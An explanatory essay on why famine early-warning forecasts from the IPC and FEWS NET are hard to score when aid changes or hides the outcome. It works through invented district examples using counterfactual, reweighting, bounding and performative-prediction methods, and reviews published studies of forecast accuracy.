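# Evaluating decision models when the outcome arrives late or never: lessons from famine early warning

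## How famine warnings work and why their outcomes are hard to observe

Famine early warning means forecasting, months ahead, where food will be so short that many people could die, so that governments and aid agencies can act in time. Two systems produce the best-known international forecasts. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is both a five-phase scale of acute food insecurity and the partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that applies it. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded body set up in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa, forecasts on a compatible scale. There are plenty of warnings to judge. For example, Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, reported that two UN agencies expected hunger to worsen in 16 places over the six months from late November 2026. But it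 is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was right, because its purpose is to bring the aid that keeps it from coming true.

A forecast for the Gaza Strip shows why outcomes are hard to observe. On 18 March 2024 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024), a panel of independent experts, projected that famine would take hold in the two northern governorates between mid-March and May. It estimated that the food entering the north in January and February covered at most 10 to 15% of the calories people needed. The committee judged that the food shortage had already passed the famine threshold, that child malnutrition very probably had too, and that deaths would soon follow. It added that the famine "can be prevented or alleviated".

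On 25 June the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) reviewed the situation again and found that the available evidence did not indicate that famine was occurring. More food had reached the north than was assumed in the projection, and agencies had expanded nutrition, water and health services.

The March forecast could have been right even though the June finding did not match it. Vos, Gustafson and colleagues wrote in *Risk of famine remains high in Gaza* that the extra food "effectively averted" the outcome, which would make the forecast right and the response a success. A more cautious reading is that the projection was never tested, because the IPC (2024) had assumed fighting of the same intensity and very low humanitarian access, and access then improved. Famine may also have occurred without being confirmed. FEWS NET concluded in May that famine was possibly under way in northern Gaza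 during April, but the committee reviewed that analysis and could not determine whether it was. The IPC did find famine in Gaza in August 2025, as Dawn's *How global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025) recounts, but that was more than a year after the forecast period ended and does not show whether there was famine in the spring of 2024.

The cautious reading is the most defensible of these. It also leaves the forecaster without a grade.

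### The scale and the famine thresholds

The IPC classifies households first and areas second. In its fact sheet on famine, the IPC (2024) describes the phases roughly as follows.

| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or minimal | Meet food and other essential needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Eat just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials |
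| 3 | Crisis | Have gaps in their food, or close them only by using up what they live from |
| 4 | Emergency | Have large gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or avoid them only by emergency measures |
| 5 | Catastrophe (household) or Famine (area) | Lack food to an extreme degree after trying everything; starvation and destitution are evident |

An area takes the highest phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. In an invented district, 45% of people are in Phase 1, 34% in Phase 2, 12% in Phase 3, 7% in Phase 4 and 2% in Phase 5. The district is in Phase 3 because Phases 3 to 5 together hold 21% of its people, though none of them holds 20% by itself. If the analysts had put 19% in those phases, the district would be in Phase 2, and the IPC calls for urgent action only from Phase 3.

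Famine needs more than the 20% rule. An area must reach three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

In a population of 100,000, the last of these thresholds means 20 deaths a day, compared with about three in sub-Saharan Africa outside a crisis. An area can therefore have many starving households without being classified as in famine. In the weeks before the March 2024 forecast, analysts placed 55% of households in northern Gaza in Catastrophe, but the area stayed in Phase 4 because deaths had probably not reached the threshold. Critics cited in Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* argue that such thresholds suit rural Africa, but that using them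 in cities and middle-income countries means mass starvation is recognised too late.

Analysts can rarely get data on all three thresholds in a war zone. The IPC therefore lets them classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" (called "Famine Likely" before 2022) when there is clear evidence that an area has reached two of the thresholds and they judge from other evidence that it has probably reached the third. As a result, a famine may be classified without a reliable count of deaths.

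### Who assesses and who projects

Analysts make a current assessment, which gives an area's phase now, and a projection, which gives the phase they expect in a coming period under assumptions they write down.

A technical working group in each country makes the IPC's classifications, usually with members from government, UN agencies and charities. Anyadike (2022), in *Famine is ‘at the Door’ in Somalia, UN Warns*, put the usual attendance at 50 to 100 analysts. The IPC collects no data of its own, so the group relies on other people's household surveys of diet, hunger and coping, along with food prices, conflict reports and nutrition data. These often point to different phases for the same place at the same time. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) has reference tables that guide the group's judgement but do not determine it. Members debate until they agree on a phase and on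 the number of people in each phase. They do this in private, as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* notes, typically two to four times a year.

FEWS NET's own analysts build what they consider the most likely scenario, without such a multi-partner consensus. *How We Make Projections* describes the result as, at its core, an "if-then" statement. The analysts classify present conditions, then make assumptions about factors such as rain, prices, conflict and the harvest. They estimate how these would affect poor households' income and food, then use that to classify the households and then the area. In the last of the eight steps, they list events that could change the projection. FEWS NET publishes a new eight-month outlook every February, June and October. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) describes this as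 two four-month projections. It also mentions that the whole service went down temporarily when US aid funding broke off in 2025.

Neither system can announce famine alone. Any finding of famine, current or projected, must go to the Famine Review Committee. According to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), the committee has four to six independent members and typically needs two to three weeks. A review also takes place when a working group cannot agree. In Pibor, a county of South Sudan, government-aligned members of the working group played down the crisis in 2020, and the committee concluded that famine was likely. For northern Gaza in March 2024, the analysts did not decide whether to project Phase 4 or Phase 5 and asked the committee for guidance, so the committee itself made the forecast described earlier. Formally declaring famine is a separate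 step, which the IPC leaves to governments and international agencies.

People confuse projections with another kind of statement, a "risk of famine", which means that famine would follow in a plausible worst case but is not the most likely outcome. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) grades the likelihood of such a scenario on a five-level verbal scale from very low to very high. FEWS NET announces a risk of famine at "moderate" but not at "low" or below. At "high", the scenario is the most likely one, and FEWS NET projects famine.

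If the assumptions hold but famine does not occur, that is evidence against a projection of famine as the most likely outcome, but very weak evidence against a statement that there was a risk of famine. In *SOMALIA* (2026), an update from November, IPC analysts withdrew a risk of famine for displaced people around Baidoa because the severe flooding it depended on had not come. One season without famine is not enough to determine whether the earlier statement was sound or alarmist. Testing that would require many such statements and a numerical definition of "moderate". Even specialists can mistake one kind of projection for another. Vos and colleagues called the March 2024 projection for Gaza a "worst-case scenario", although the committee had presented it as the most likely one.

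### Four reasons the outcome goes missing

Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but only after a delay. Hunger takes time to lead to malnutrition and then death, and estimates of the number of deaths take even longer. When the World Peace Foundation (2024) listed the committee's cases, it had to record deaths in Gaza and Sudan as "Not known".

In other cases waiting does not help, because the outcome is counterfactual. A projection describes what will happen if its assumptions hold. If they fail for any reason, nobody can observe the outcome it describes. For example, nobody can observe what would have happened in northern Gaza if food deliveries had stayed at their February level, whether or not the warning caused the increase. To judge aid, evaluators would need to know the untreated outcome, meaning what would have happened without the aid or other action that followed the forecast.

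Action triggered by a forecast can also censor the outcome. This is a special case of the last problem, and a worse one, because the forecast determines which untreated outcomes we can't observe. Seyffer and colleagues report that a Red Cross drought plan in Zimbabwe includes food-security measures that start when FEWS NET projects Phase 4, so we can't observe what would have happened without those measures in the places with the gravest forecasts. The places left for checking are the ones forecasters were least worried about, which makes them a poor sample for testing whether grave forecasts are accurate.

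Finally, the outcome may be an estimate. No instrument measures food insecurity directly, and most studies treat the current assessment as the truth, although it relies on the same kind of expert judgement as the projection. For northern Gaza in April 2024, FEWS NET and the committee did not agree on whether famine thresholds had been passed. The IPC also states in its manual that its assessments are not designed to measure the impact of aid and should not be used to do so.

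### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most tests of famine forecasts set these difficulties aside and compare each projection with the assessment of current conditions that analysts later made for the same area. In an invented example, forecasters make 100 projections of whether an area will be in Phase 3 or worse.

| | Later assessed in Phase 3 or worse | Later assessed below Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
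| Projected in Phase 3 or worse | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Projected below Phase 3 | 4 misses | 76 correct all-clears |

Accuracy is the share of all projections that matched the outcome. Here, 12 warnings and 76 projections of no crisis did so, out of 100 projections, or 88%. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a crisis, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of crises that were preceded by a warning, 12 out of 16, or 75%.

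Accuracy overstates forecasters' skill when crises are uncommon. A forecaster who never issued a warning would be 84% accurate on this table, with a recall of zero. The effect is extreme for famine itself. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* counts only two famine findings in more than 10,000 area assessments between 2017 and 2023.

If 18 of the 20 areas under warning would have fallen into crisis without aid, and early aid prevented six of those crises, the table counts those six areas as false alarms. Measured against what would have happened without aid, precision was 90% rather than 60%, and recall was 82% rather than 75%. Only two of the eight apparent false alarms were cases of acting in vain, meaning early action against a disaster that was not going to happen anyway. More effective aid therefore makes the forecasters look less accurate, and nobody can tell from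 the table alone which of the eight areas were saved by aid and which were never going to fall into crisis.

The real record has the same ambiguity. By October 2024, the IPC had counted four confirmed famines in 15 years: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. It separately listed three famine projections, for Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Gaza in 2024. The list would look the same whether those projections were false alarms or warnings that helped prevent famine.

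### A good forecast and a good decision

Even a perfect score for the forecast would not show that acting on it was worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability of a crisis without aid, *L* the loss the crisis would cause, *e* the share of that loss that early aid prevents, and *C* the cost of the aid, with *L* and *C* in the same unit. On average, acting pays when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

If a crisis would cost ten times as much as the aid, and the aid would prevent half the loss, then acting is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability of a crisis, is above 20%. Even a warning that is wrong three times in four would therefore be worth heeding. If the aid comes so late that it prevents only a twentieth of the loss, acting is not worthwhile even when the crisis is certain. Precision and recall, measured against what would have happened without aid, are evidence about *p* but not about *e*, the share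 of the loss that aid prevents, which depends on roads, money, armies and timing. The IPC makes the same distinction in its manual, calling the decisions that follow a classification "a separate and distinct process".

The IPC has chosen to guard more against false alarms than against missed famines. Anyadike reports that the bar of evidence for famine is deliberately high, to rule out false alarms and keep donors' confidence. Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey, who both sat on the committee that reviewed Gaza, point out that there are "relatively few protections" against missing a famine that is under way. In the terms of the table, the rules accept lower recall in return for higher precision. That would be reasonable if donors responded fully to Phase 4, but José López, the IPC's programme manager, told Anyadike that they tend to wait to hear whether there is famine. Since one of the thresholds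 is a death rate, a donor who waits for a finding of famine will usually act when much of the harm that early aid could have prevented has already happened.

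## What theory says can be learned when action changes the outcome

Statisticians describe the missing untreated outcome with a notation called potential outcomes. Each district has two potential outcomes for the coming season. Y(0) is what happens if no aid comes, and Y(1) is what happens if it does. Each equals 1 if the district reaches Emergency (Phase 4) or worse, and 0 otherwise. We observe only one of them, Y, which is Y(1) in a district that got aid and Y(0) in a district that did not. A forecast meant to guide aid is a forecast of Y(0), since donors need to know what will happen if they send no aid. (If the forecasters assumed some aid, Y(0) is the outcome at that level of aid.) But evaluators can score the forecast only against Y.

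### The same forecast, scored twice

In an invented example, 20 of 100 districts would reach Emergency without aid. A model flags 20 districts, including 16 of the 20 at risk. Its precision and recall against Y(0), the outcome without aid, are therefore both 16 out of 20, or 80%. Aid then reaches 15 of the flagged districts, 12 of them at risk, and keeps nine of those 12 from reaching Emergency.

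| Districts | Number | Would reach Emergency without aid | Reached Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and aided | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Flagged, not aided | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Not flagged, not aided | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 11 |

Nobody can observe the third column in full. An evaluator can see from the last column that seven of the 20 flagged districts reached Emergency, so observed precision is 35%. The model flagged seven of the 11 emergencies, so observed recall is 64%.

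This error differs between models, so evaluators can't rely on the observed scores to choose between them. A rival model whose 16 correct flags all fall on districts that no convoy can reach would also have a true precision of 80%, but its observed precision would be 80% too, because nobody could avert the outcomes it predicted. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) proved a general version of this for the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Averaging a model's AUC among treated people with its AUC among untreated people understates the performance of a model that gives high scores to the people the treatment helps most, so evaluators who use the average can choose the worse of two models.

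*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation of 100,000 cases in which both potential outcomes were known. Without treatment, 40% of cases would have ended badly, but only 17% did. The paper compared a model trained on observed outcomes with one trained to predict Y(0), the outcome without treatment. The first model scored better against observed outcomes, but the ranking reversed when both were scored against Y(0).

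Coston and colleagues then turned to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Again the standard model scored better against observed outcomes, and the model of Y(0) scored better on a corrected measure. Nobody knows Y(0) for the calls staff investigated, so they also looked at the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home. If staff had investigated the half of calls each model ranked riskiest, the standard model would have caught just over half of those cases and the model of Y(0) would have caught 73%. This supports the corrected measure, provided the social workers judged risk well.

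### Scoring only the districts that got no aid

The simplest correction is to drop the aided districts. Four of the five flagged districts that got no aid reached Emergency, which gives the true precision of 80%.

The estimate is right because, among the flagged districts in this example, aid was unrelated to risk. In both groups 80% of districts were at risk, 12 of the 15 that received aid and four of the five that didn't. The general condition, called exchangeability, is that aid must be as good as random among districts that look the same in everything the evaluators recorded. The data can't confirm this, since Y(0) is missing for every aided district. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only five unaided districts, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

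Recall calculated only from unaided districts is too low, even when exchangeability holds. The 85 unaided districts had eight emergencies, and the model had flagged four of them, so recall appears to be 50%. But aid went only to flagged districts, so excluding aided districts removes many of the model's correct warnings and none of its misses.

Reweighting fixes this. A flagged district had a one in four chance of going without aid, so each unaided flagged district should count as four. The four emergencies among them then count as 16. Unflagged districts never got aid, so each counts once, and the four emergencies among them remain four misses. Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. With real data, evaluators must estimate each district's chance of getting aid from its recorded features, and errors in those estimates carry over into the recall figure.

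Doubly robust estimates add some insurance. Evaluators fit two models of their own, separate from the forecasting model they are scoring. One estimates π, a district's chance of getting aid, and the other estimates *m*, its risk of Emergency without aid. The estimate of Y(0) for each district is

*m* + (1 − T) / (1 − π) × (Y − *m*),

where T is 1 if the district got aid and 0 if it did not. For an aided district the second term vanishes, leaving the estimated risk. For an unaided district the second term corrects that estimate using what happened, with extra weight if districts like it usually got aid.

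Suppose the evaluators wrongly put *m* at 60% for every flagged district, which gives 12 at-risk districts among the 20. The five unaided districts had four emergencies, one more than the three estimated. Multiplying that difference by the correct weight of four adds four districts, making 16 and a precision of 80%. If *m* is correctly set at 80%, the difference is zero, so the estimate is 80% even if the weight is wrong. If both are wrong, with *m* at 60% and a weight of two, the estimate is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

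A simulation in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) followed the same pattern. The doubly robust estimate of the AUC was within about 0.3% of the truth when either model was right, but was biased when both were wrong. Reweighting with a wrong model of treatment was worse than making no correction, with an error of 4.7% compared with 2.1%.

These methods also assume that aid to one district does not change the outcome in another. Coston and colleagues thought the equivalent assumption reasonable for child-welfare investigations, but it is less plausible for food aid, which can lower grain prices in the next district or draw hungry people across the boundary.

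### When aid goes to the worst places first

Aid agencies try to reach the people in greatest danger, and the better they do this, the worse these corrections work. In a variant of the example, all 15 aided districts are at risk, but only one of the five unaided flagged districts is. Aid still averts nine emergencies, so six aided districts reach Emergency, as does the one unaided district at risk. Observed precision is again seven out of 20, or 35%. Scoring only the unaided flagged districts gives one out of five, or 20%, which is even further from the true 80%. Giving each of the five a weight of four does not help, because as a group they are at much lower risk than the aided districts they are meant to represent.

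Recording how the agencies chose would not solve this. Suppose they ranked the flagged districts on a published severity index and aided the top 15. Evaluators who have the index know everything that determined the aid, so exchangeability holds. But a district in the top 15 had no chance of going without aid, so its weight would be one divided by zero. The methods require positivity, meaning that every kind of district sometimes goes without aid. Chen and colleagues point out that hospitals break this condition when they offer help to every patient above a fixed risk score. The Red Cross plan in Zimbabwe, which starts food-security measures when FEWS NET projects Phase 4, uses the same kind of rule.

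An outcome model can still give an estimate for the worst districts, but only by extrapolating from milder ones, and nothing that happened in the worst districts can correct that estimate. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who goes without aid.

Another option is to use an outside estimate of aid's effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) separates two easily confused checks, whether the assumed effect of treatment is correct and whether the predicted risks are correct if that effect is. For the first, it recommends repeating the evaluation with effects 10% or 20% larger or smaller.

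In the worst-first example, aid averted nine of 15 emergencies, or 60%. An evaluator who knew this rate could infer that the six remaining emergencies were 40% of the original number, which must have been 15. Adding the one unaided emergency gives 16 out of 20, so the true precision is 80%. If the evaluator assumed an effect one-fifth smaller (48%), the estimated precision would be 63%. An effect one-tenth larger (66%) is impossible, since it would imply more than 17 at-risk districts among the 15 that received aid. The outcomes can therefore rule out some assumed effects, but the estimated precision still depends heavily on which of the remaining effects the evaluator picks.

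### Bounds instead of a single score

Evaluators can also make weaker assumptions and accept a range of estimates. In the original example, suppose only that aid never pushes a district into Emergency. The three aided districts that reached Emergency would then have done so without aid too. Aid might have saved all of the other 12 aided districts, or none of them. Counting the four unaided emergencies, between seven and 19 of the 20 flagged districts would have reached Emergency without aid, so precision is between 35% and 95%. The four misses were in unaided districts, so their number is known exactly, and recall is between 64% and 83%.

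Provided aid does no harm, scoring the model against observed outcomes gives the lowest precision the data allow, which here is the uncorrected 35%. If aid might do harm, it could have caused the three emergencies that followed it, and the lower bound falls to 20%. These bounds require neither exchangeability nor positivity, so they still hold when aid goes to the worst cases first. In that version of the example, the bounds are 35% and 80%, and the true precision is 80%.

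A range of 35% to 95% is too wide to tell a good model from a poor one. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrowed such ranges, building on work by the economist Charles Manski from 1989 onwards. They let unrecorded factors influence who is treated, but limit how much the risk can differ between treated and untreated cases that look alike. If evaluators accept that the share at risk among aided flagged districts is within 20 percentage points of the 80% among unaided ones, precision is between 65% and 95%. If they are confident that aid went to places at least as risky as those left out, precision is between 80% and 95%. The agencies' practice of going to the worst places first, which ruins reweighting, supports this second assumption.

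The cap is a judgement, so Rambachan and colleagues also ask how large it must be before a conclusion fails. In the example, the claim that at least half the flagged districts were at risk holds until the gap reaches 40 points. The team applied this method to personal loans at an Australian bank, which observes defaults only on loans it makes. Ignoring unrecorded factors, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and the team calculated how strong those factors would have to be for the difference to disappear. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) likewise derives the tightest possible range for cases where the assumptions needed for an exact answer are hard to defend.

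Nobody can run a new trial every time a model is updated. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to bound what would happen under a new model. The method's central assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The trial data can refute this assumption but cannot prove it. It is false if two trialled models disagreed about some patients and those patients did better on average under the model that was wrong about them.

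Their method suits diagnosis, where doctors can establish later whether a patient really had pneumonia. It requires that predictions do not change the correct answer and that evaluators can usually learn what it was. The method cannot be applied directly to famine, because the correct answer is Y(0), which cannot be observed once aid is given.

Even perfect knowledge of Y(0) would not tell us how much a warning helped. The model correctly flagged 16 districts, so aid guided by it could avert at most 16 emergencies, and it averted nine. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) finds that the number of correct warnings sets this upper limit only if evaluators count just the first alert in each case. When repeated predictions were pooled over time, the count was sometimes far above the number of outcomes prevented and sometimes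 far below it. This matters for famine forecasts because they cover the same districts several times a year.

### Forecasts that change the data they learn from

The discussion so far has treated the model as fixed, but in practice forecasters learn from past outcomes, including those that earlier forecasts changed. Economists worried about forecasts changing outcomes long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still come true.

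The modern version is performative prediction, which Perdomo and three colleagues set out in 2020. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have had a smaller average error on the data that followed from its own use.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its average error on D(θ), the data it brings about, is smaller than any other model's error on the data that model would bring about.

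Forecasters who keep retraining on new outcomes can at best hope to reach a stable model, since they never see the data that other models would have produced. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the main result of 2020, which gives a condition for reaching one. The data must respond only weakly to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the measure of error curves. Retraining then settles on a stable model whose error is close to the lowest possible. Otherwise it may never settle.

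A hypothetical district shows both cases. Its risk of Emergency without aid is 80%, and donors respond in proportion to the forecast, so each point of forecast risk lowers the actual risk by 0.6 points. If forecasters publish 80%, Emergency occurs 32% of the time. If they then publish 32%, it occurs 61% of the time. If they keep publishing the last observed rate, the next rates are 44% and 54%, and the rate gradually settles at 50%, where the forecast matches what happens. But a donor who reads that forecast as the risk without aid underestimates the risk by 30 points.

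Now suppose the risk is 80% without aid, and donors send aid that cuts it to 30% only when the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% then leads to a rate of 30%, and a forecast of 30% leads to a rate of 80%, so with retraining the forecast alternates between the two forever. No forecast matches the rate that follows it. Aid triggers produce this kind of sudden jump in risk, which the 2020 result excluded.

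More recently, Perdomo proved that forecasters who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly people respond. Predictions are calibrated if events given a 50% chance happen half the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to any way predictions change the data, including changes to the circumstances on which forecasts are based as well as to the outcomes, though the stable result may be a random mixture of models.

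This is less reassuring for a donor than it sounds. In the district with the trigger, forecasters could publish exactly 50% on a randomly chosen 40% of occasions and slightly above 50% on the rest. Emergency would follow half the time, as forecast, but chance would determine whether anybody got aid.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can have the largest error of any possible forecast. In his example, the forecast nearly fulfils itself, because the true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. The calibrated forecast is about 50% and has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting either 0% or 100% gives an error of only 0.01. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast under which the event almost never happens to the one under which it almost always does, even if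 the event is famine. Perdomo and others have therefore proposed scoring predictions partly by the outcomes they bring about.

Many forecasters want their predictions to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which students may not graduate and then help them, which makes the predictions harder to evaluate. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing whether predictions change outcomes by giving different groups different predictions and comparing the results. They calculate how many interventions the test needs, and find that with too few, it can't distinguish a real influence from none. Famine forecasters issue few grave warnings, and altering one for an experiment would be hard to justify.

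### A model can stay accurate while its use does harm

Effective aid lowers measured accuracy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can also do harm while its accuracy stays steady after deployment.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to treat fewer people, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

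In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all get radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive. Without it, only 20 of the fast-growing group survive, while survival in the slow-growing group is unchanged. So 20 more patients die under the new policy. The model predicted that the fast-growing group would do worse, and the gap between the groups is now wider, so its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

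The proof covers the simplest case, in which the model divides patients into two groups. The AUC is then the average of two shares: the share of people with the outcome whom the model scored high, and the share of people without it whom the model scored low. The old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats one group, so only one group's treatment changes and only its outcome rate can change. If the high-scoring group's rate rises or the low-scoring group's rate falls, the gap between the two rates widens and both shares increase. If the gap narrows, both shares decrease. A change in AUC therefore shows only whether the gap widened or narrowed, not whether the outcome is good or bad or whether treatment was added or removed.

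With those two facts, however, a change in the AUC can be read:

| Who got treatment before | Who gets it under the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one | Those with poor prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Those with poor prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

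The first row covers new famine aid for flagged districts. In the 100 districts, the AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.75 because aid averted nine emergencies, so an agency that dropped the model because of this fall would lose a model that worked. The second row covers an agency that used to aid every district but, after a budget cut, aids only those flagged. In that case, a fall in the AUC means instead that emergencies are appearing in the districts that lost their aid.

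The table depends on strong simplifications: two groups, a fixed cut-off, an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, and no other change over time. Real aid programmes violate all of these, so the table can suggest what a change in accuracy might mean but cannot replace measuring outcomes. The negative result is more robust, because one counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment does not guarantee safety.

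Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly prove that if a model is calibrated to outcomes both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. In the 100 districts, the flagged group's rate of Emergency was 80% without aid and 35% with it. The rate could have stayed at 80% only if the aid had averted nothing. This result is consistent with Perdomo's finding that forecasts can shape events and remain calibrated, because his forecasts have to match only the outcomes that follow their publication, whereas van Amsterdam and colleagues require one model to match outcomes from both before and after deployment.

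Even a perfectly calibrated prediction can mislead a decision-maker. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a case where one believes a treatment helps, then sees such a prediction based on past cases. She is wrong about how much treatment those cases received, so she takes the good outcome it predicts as evidence that treatment does harm, and withholds it. When she learns the true level of past treatment, the same prediction leads her to the right decision. A famine forecast carries the same risk if donors don't know how much aid the forecasters assumed.

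## Scoring past projections against later assessments

Evaluators of famine forecasts have rarely tried to estimate what would have happened without aid. In most studies, they count a projection as a hit if the projected phase matches the later assessment of then-current conditions. Nearly all of these studies are about FEWS NET.

Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, compared projections with later assessments for Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. They found that accuracy was high overall but lower in the northeast, where food shortages are generally worst. Accuracy also fell significantly during the El Niño of 2015–16, a Pacific warming that disrupted East African rains. Results were mixed for districts that went from food security into crisis.

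A chapter of Krishnamurthy Reddiar's *Food Security Tipping Points* (2020), adapted from a paper with Choularton and Peter Kareiva, extended the method to six countries in the Horn of Africa. The study scored FEWS NET's mid-term projections, which cover the second four months of each outlook. It excluded areas that were food secure throughout and weighted the results by population. Accuracy ranged from 80% in South Sudan to 95% in Uganda.

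Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, found that projections for 25 countries were 84% accurate, but accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity became more severe. They scored the projections on half-degree grid cells, roughly 55 kilometres across. Their companion paper, *Visualizing trends in food security across Africa, 2009–2020* (2021), explains that FEWS NET's own livelihood zones are difficult to work with because they vary in size and change over time.

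Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024), in *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, objected that a grid turns one large zone into many data points. They split each country into areas that share a district and a livelihood zone, and gave each area equal weight. They then compared the near-term projection with the assessment in the next report and found an accuracy of 78%.

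Seyffer and colleagues tested FEWS NET and IPC projections in Somalia. They compared each FEWS NET mid-term projection with an assessment from the first month it covered. The IPC's calendar did not allow this, so they compared IPC projections with an assessment made just after the projected period ended. FEWS NET was right in 61.8% of cases and the IPC in 64.5%. The pairing rules and lead times differed, so this gap does not show that the IPC forecasts better.

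| Study | Places and years | Unit | Projection scored | Exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krishnamurthy Reddiar | Six countries in the Horn, 2011–2019 | Districts or livelihood zones | Mid-term | 80% to 95%, by country |
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | Grid cells | Mid-term | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | Livelihood zones within districts | Near-term | 78% |
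| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | Districts | Mid-term (FEWS NET), first projection (IPC) | 61.8% (FEWS NET), 64.5% (IPC) |

FEWS NET's accuracy in Somalia is 85% in Krishnamurthy Reddiar's study, 62% in Seyffer's and 57% in Bertetti's. The studies cover different years and use different map units, weights and treatments of aid. Nobody has rescored one set of projections under all three sets of scoring rules, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rules rather than from harder years.

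All of these figures also share a weakness, because FEWS NET's analysts make both the projection and the assessment it is scored against. If analysts who expected Phase 3 are inclined to find Phase 3, the forecasts will look more accurate than they are. Seyffer and colleagues therefore call their test a check of internal consistency and not an independent validation.

### Skill over a forecast of no change

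A hit rate of 78% is hard to judge without knowing how easy the task was, so Bertetti and colleagues scored three simple rules on the same areas. Repeating the last assessed phase (the no-change baseline) was right 76% of the time, taking the worse of the last two phases 74%, and repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier 67%.

Skill over the no-change baseline is the improvement that forecasters achieved, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

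(78 − 76) / (100 − 76) = 2 / 24, or about 8%.

A perfect forecaster would score 100% on this measure, and one who did no better than repeating the last phase would score 0%. The two inputs are rounded, so the true score could be from about 4% to 12%.

Accuracy is high mainly because most areas seldom change phase. Bertetti and colleagues found about 92% accuracy in Uganda, and they point out that the country is food secure most of the time, so a projection of Phase 1 is usually correct. If 70 of 100 areas never change, the forecasters and the no-change rule might both get all 70 right. If the forecasters then score 78% overall and the rule scores 76%, the forecasters were right in eight of the other 30 areas (27%) and the rule in six (20%). Skill is 8% with or without the stable areas, because the forecasters have two more hits than the rule out of a possible 24. Skill is therefore better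 than accuracy for comparing a stable country with a volatile one.

Effective aid also lowers the measured skill of projections. If analysts warn that a Phase 3 district is heading for Phase 4, and aid then keeps it at Phase 3, their warning counts as an error, even though a rule that always predicts no change would be marked correct.

The skill measure also weights every area equally, while a donor cares most about places that are getting worse. The no-change rule misses all of these by construction. Krishnamurthy Reddiar counted 3,014 cases in the Horn in which an area worsened to Phase 3 or beyond, and FEWS NET had projected 1,949 of them, or 65%. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that the projections contain information a donor could not get from the last map. But the 65% measures only recall, and nobody can calculate the precision of those warnings without knowing how many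 projected deteriorations never happened.

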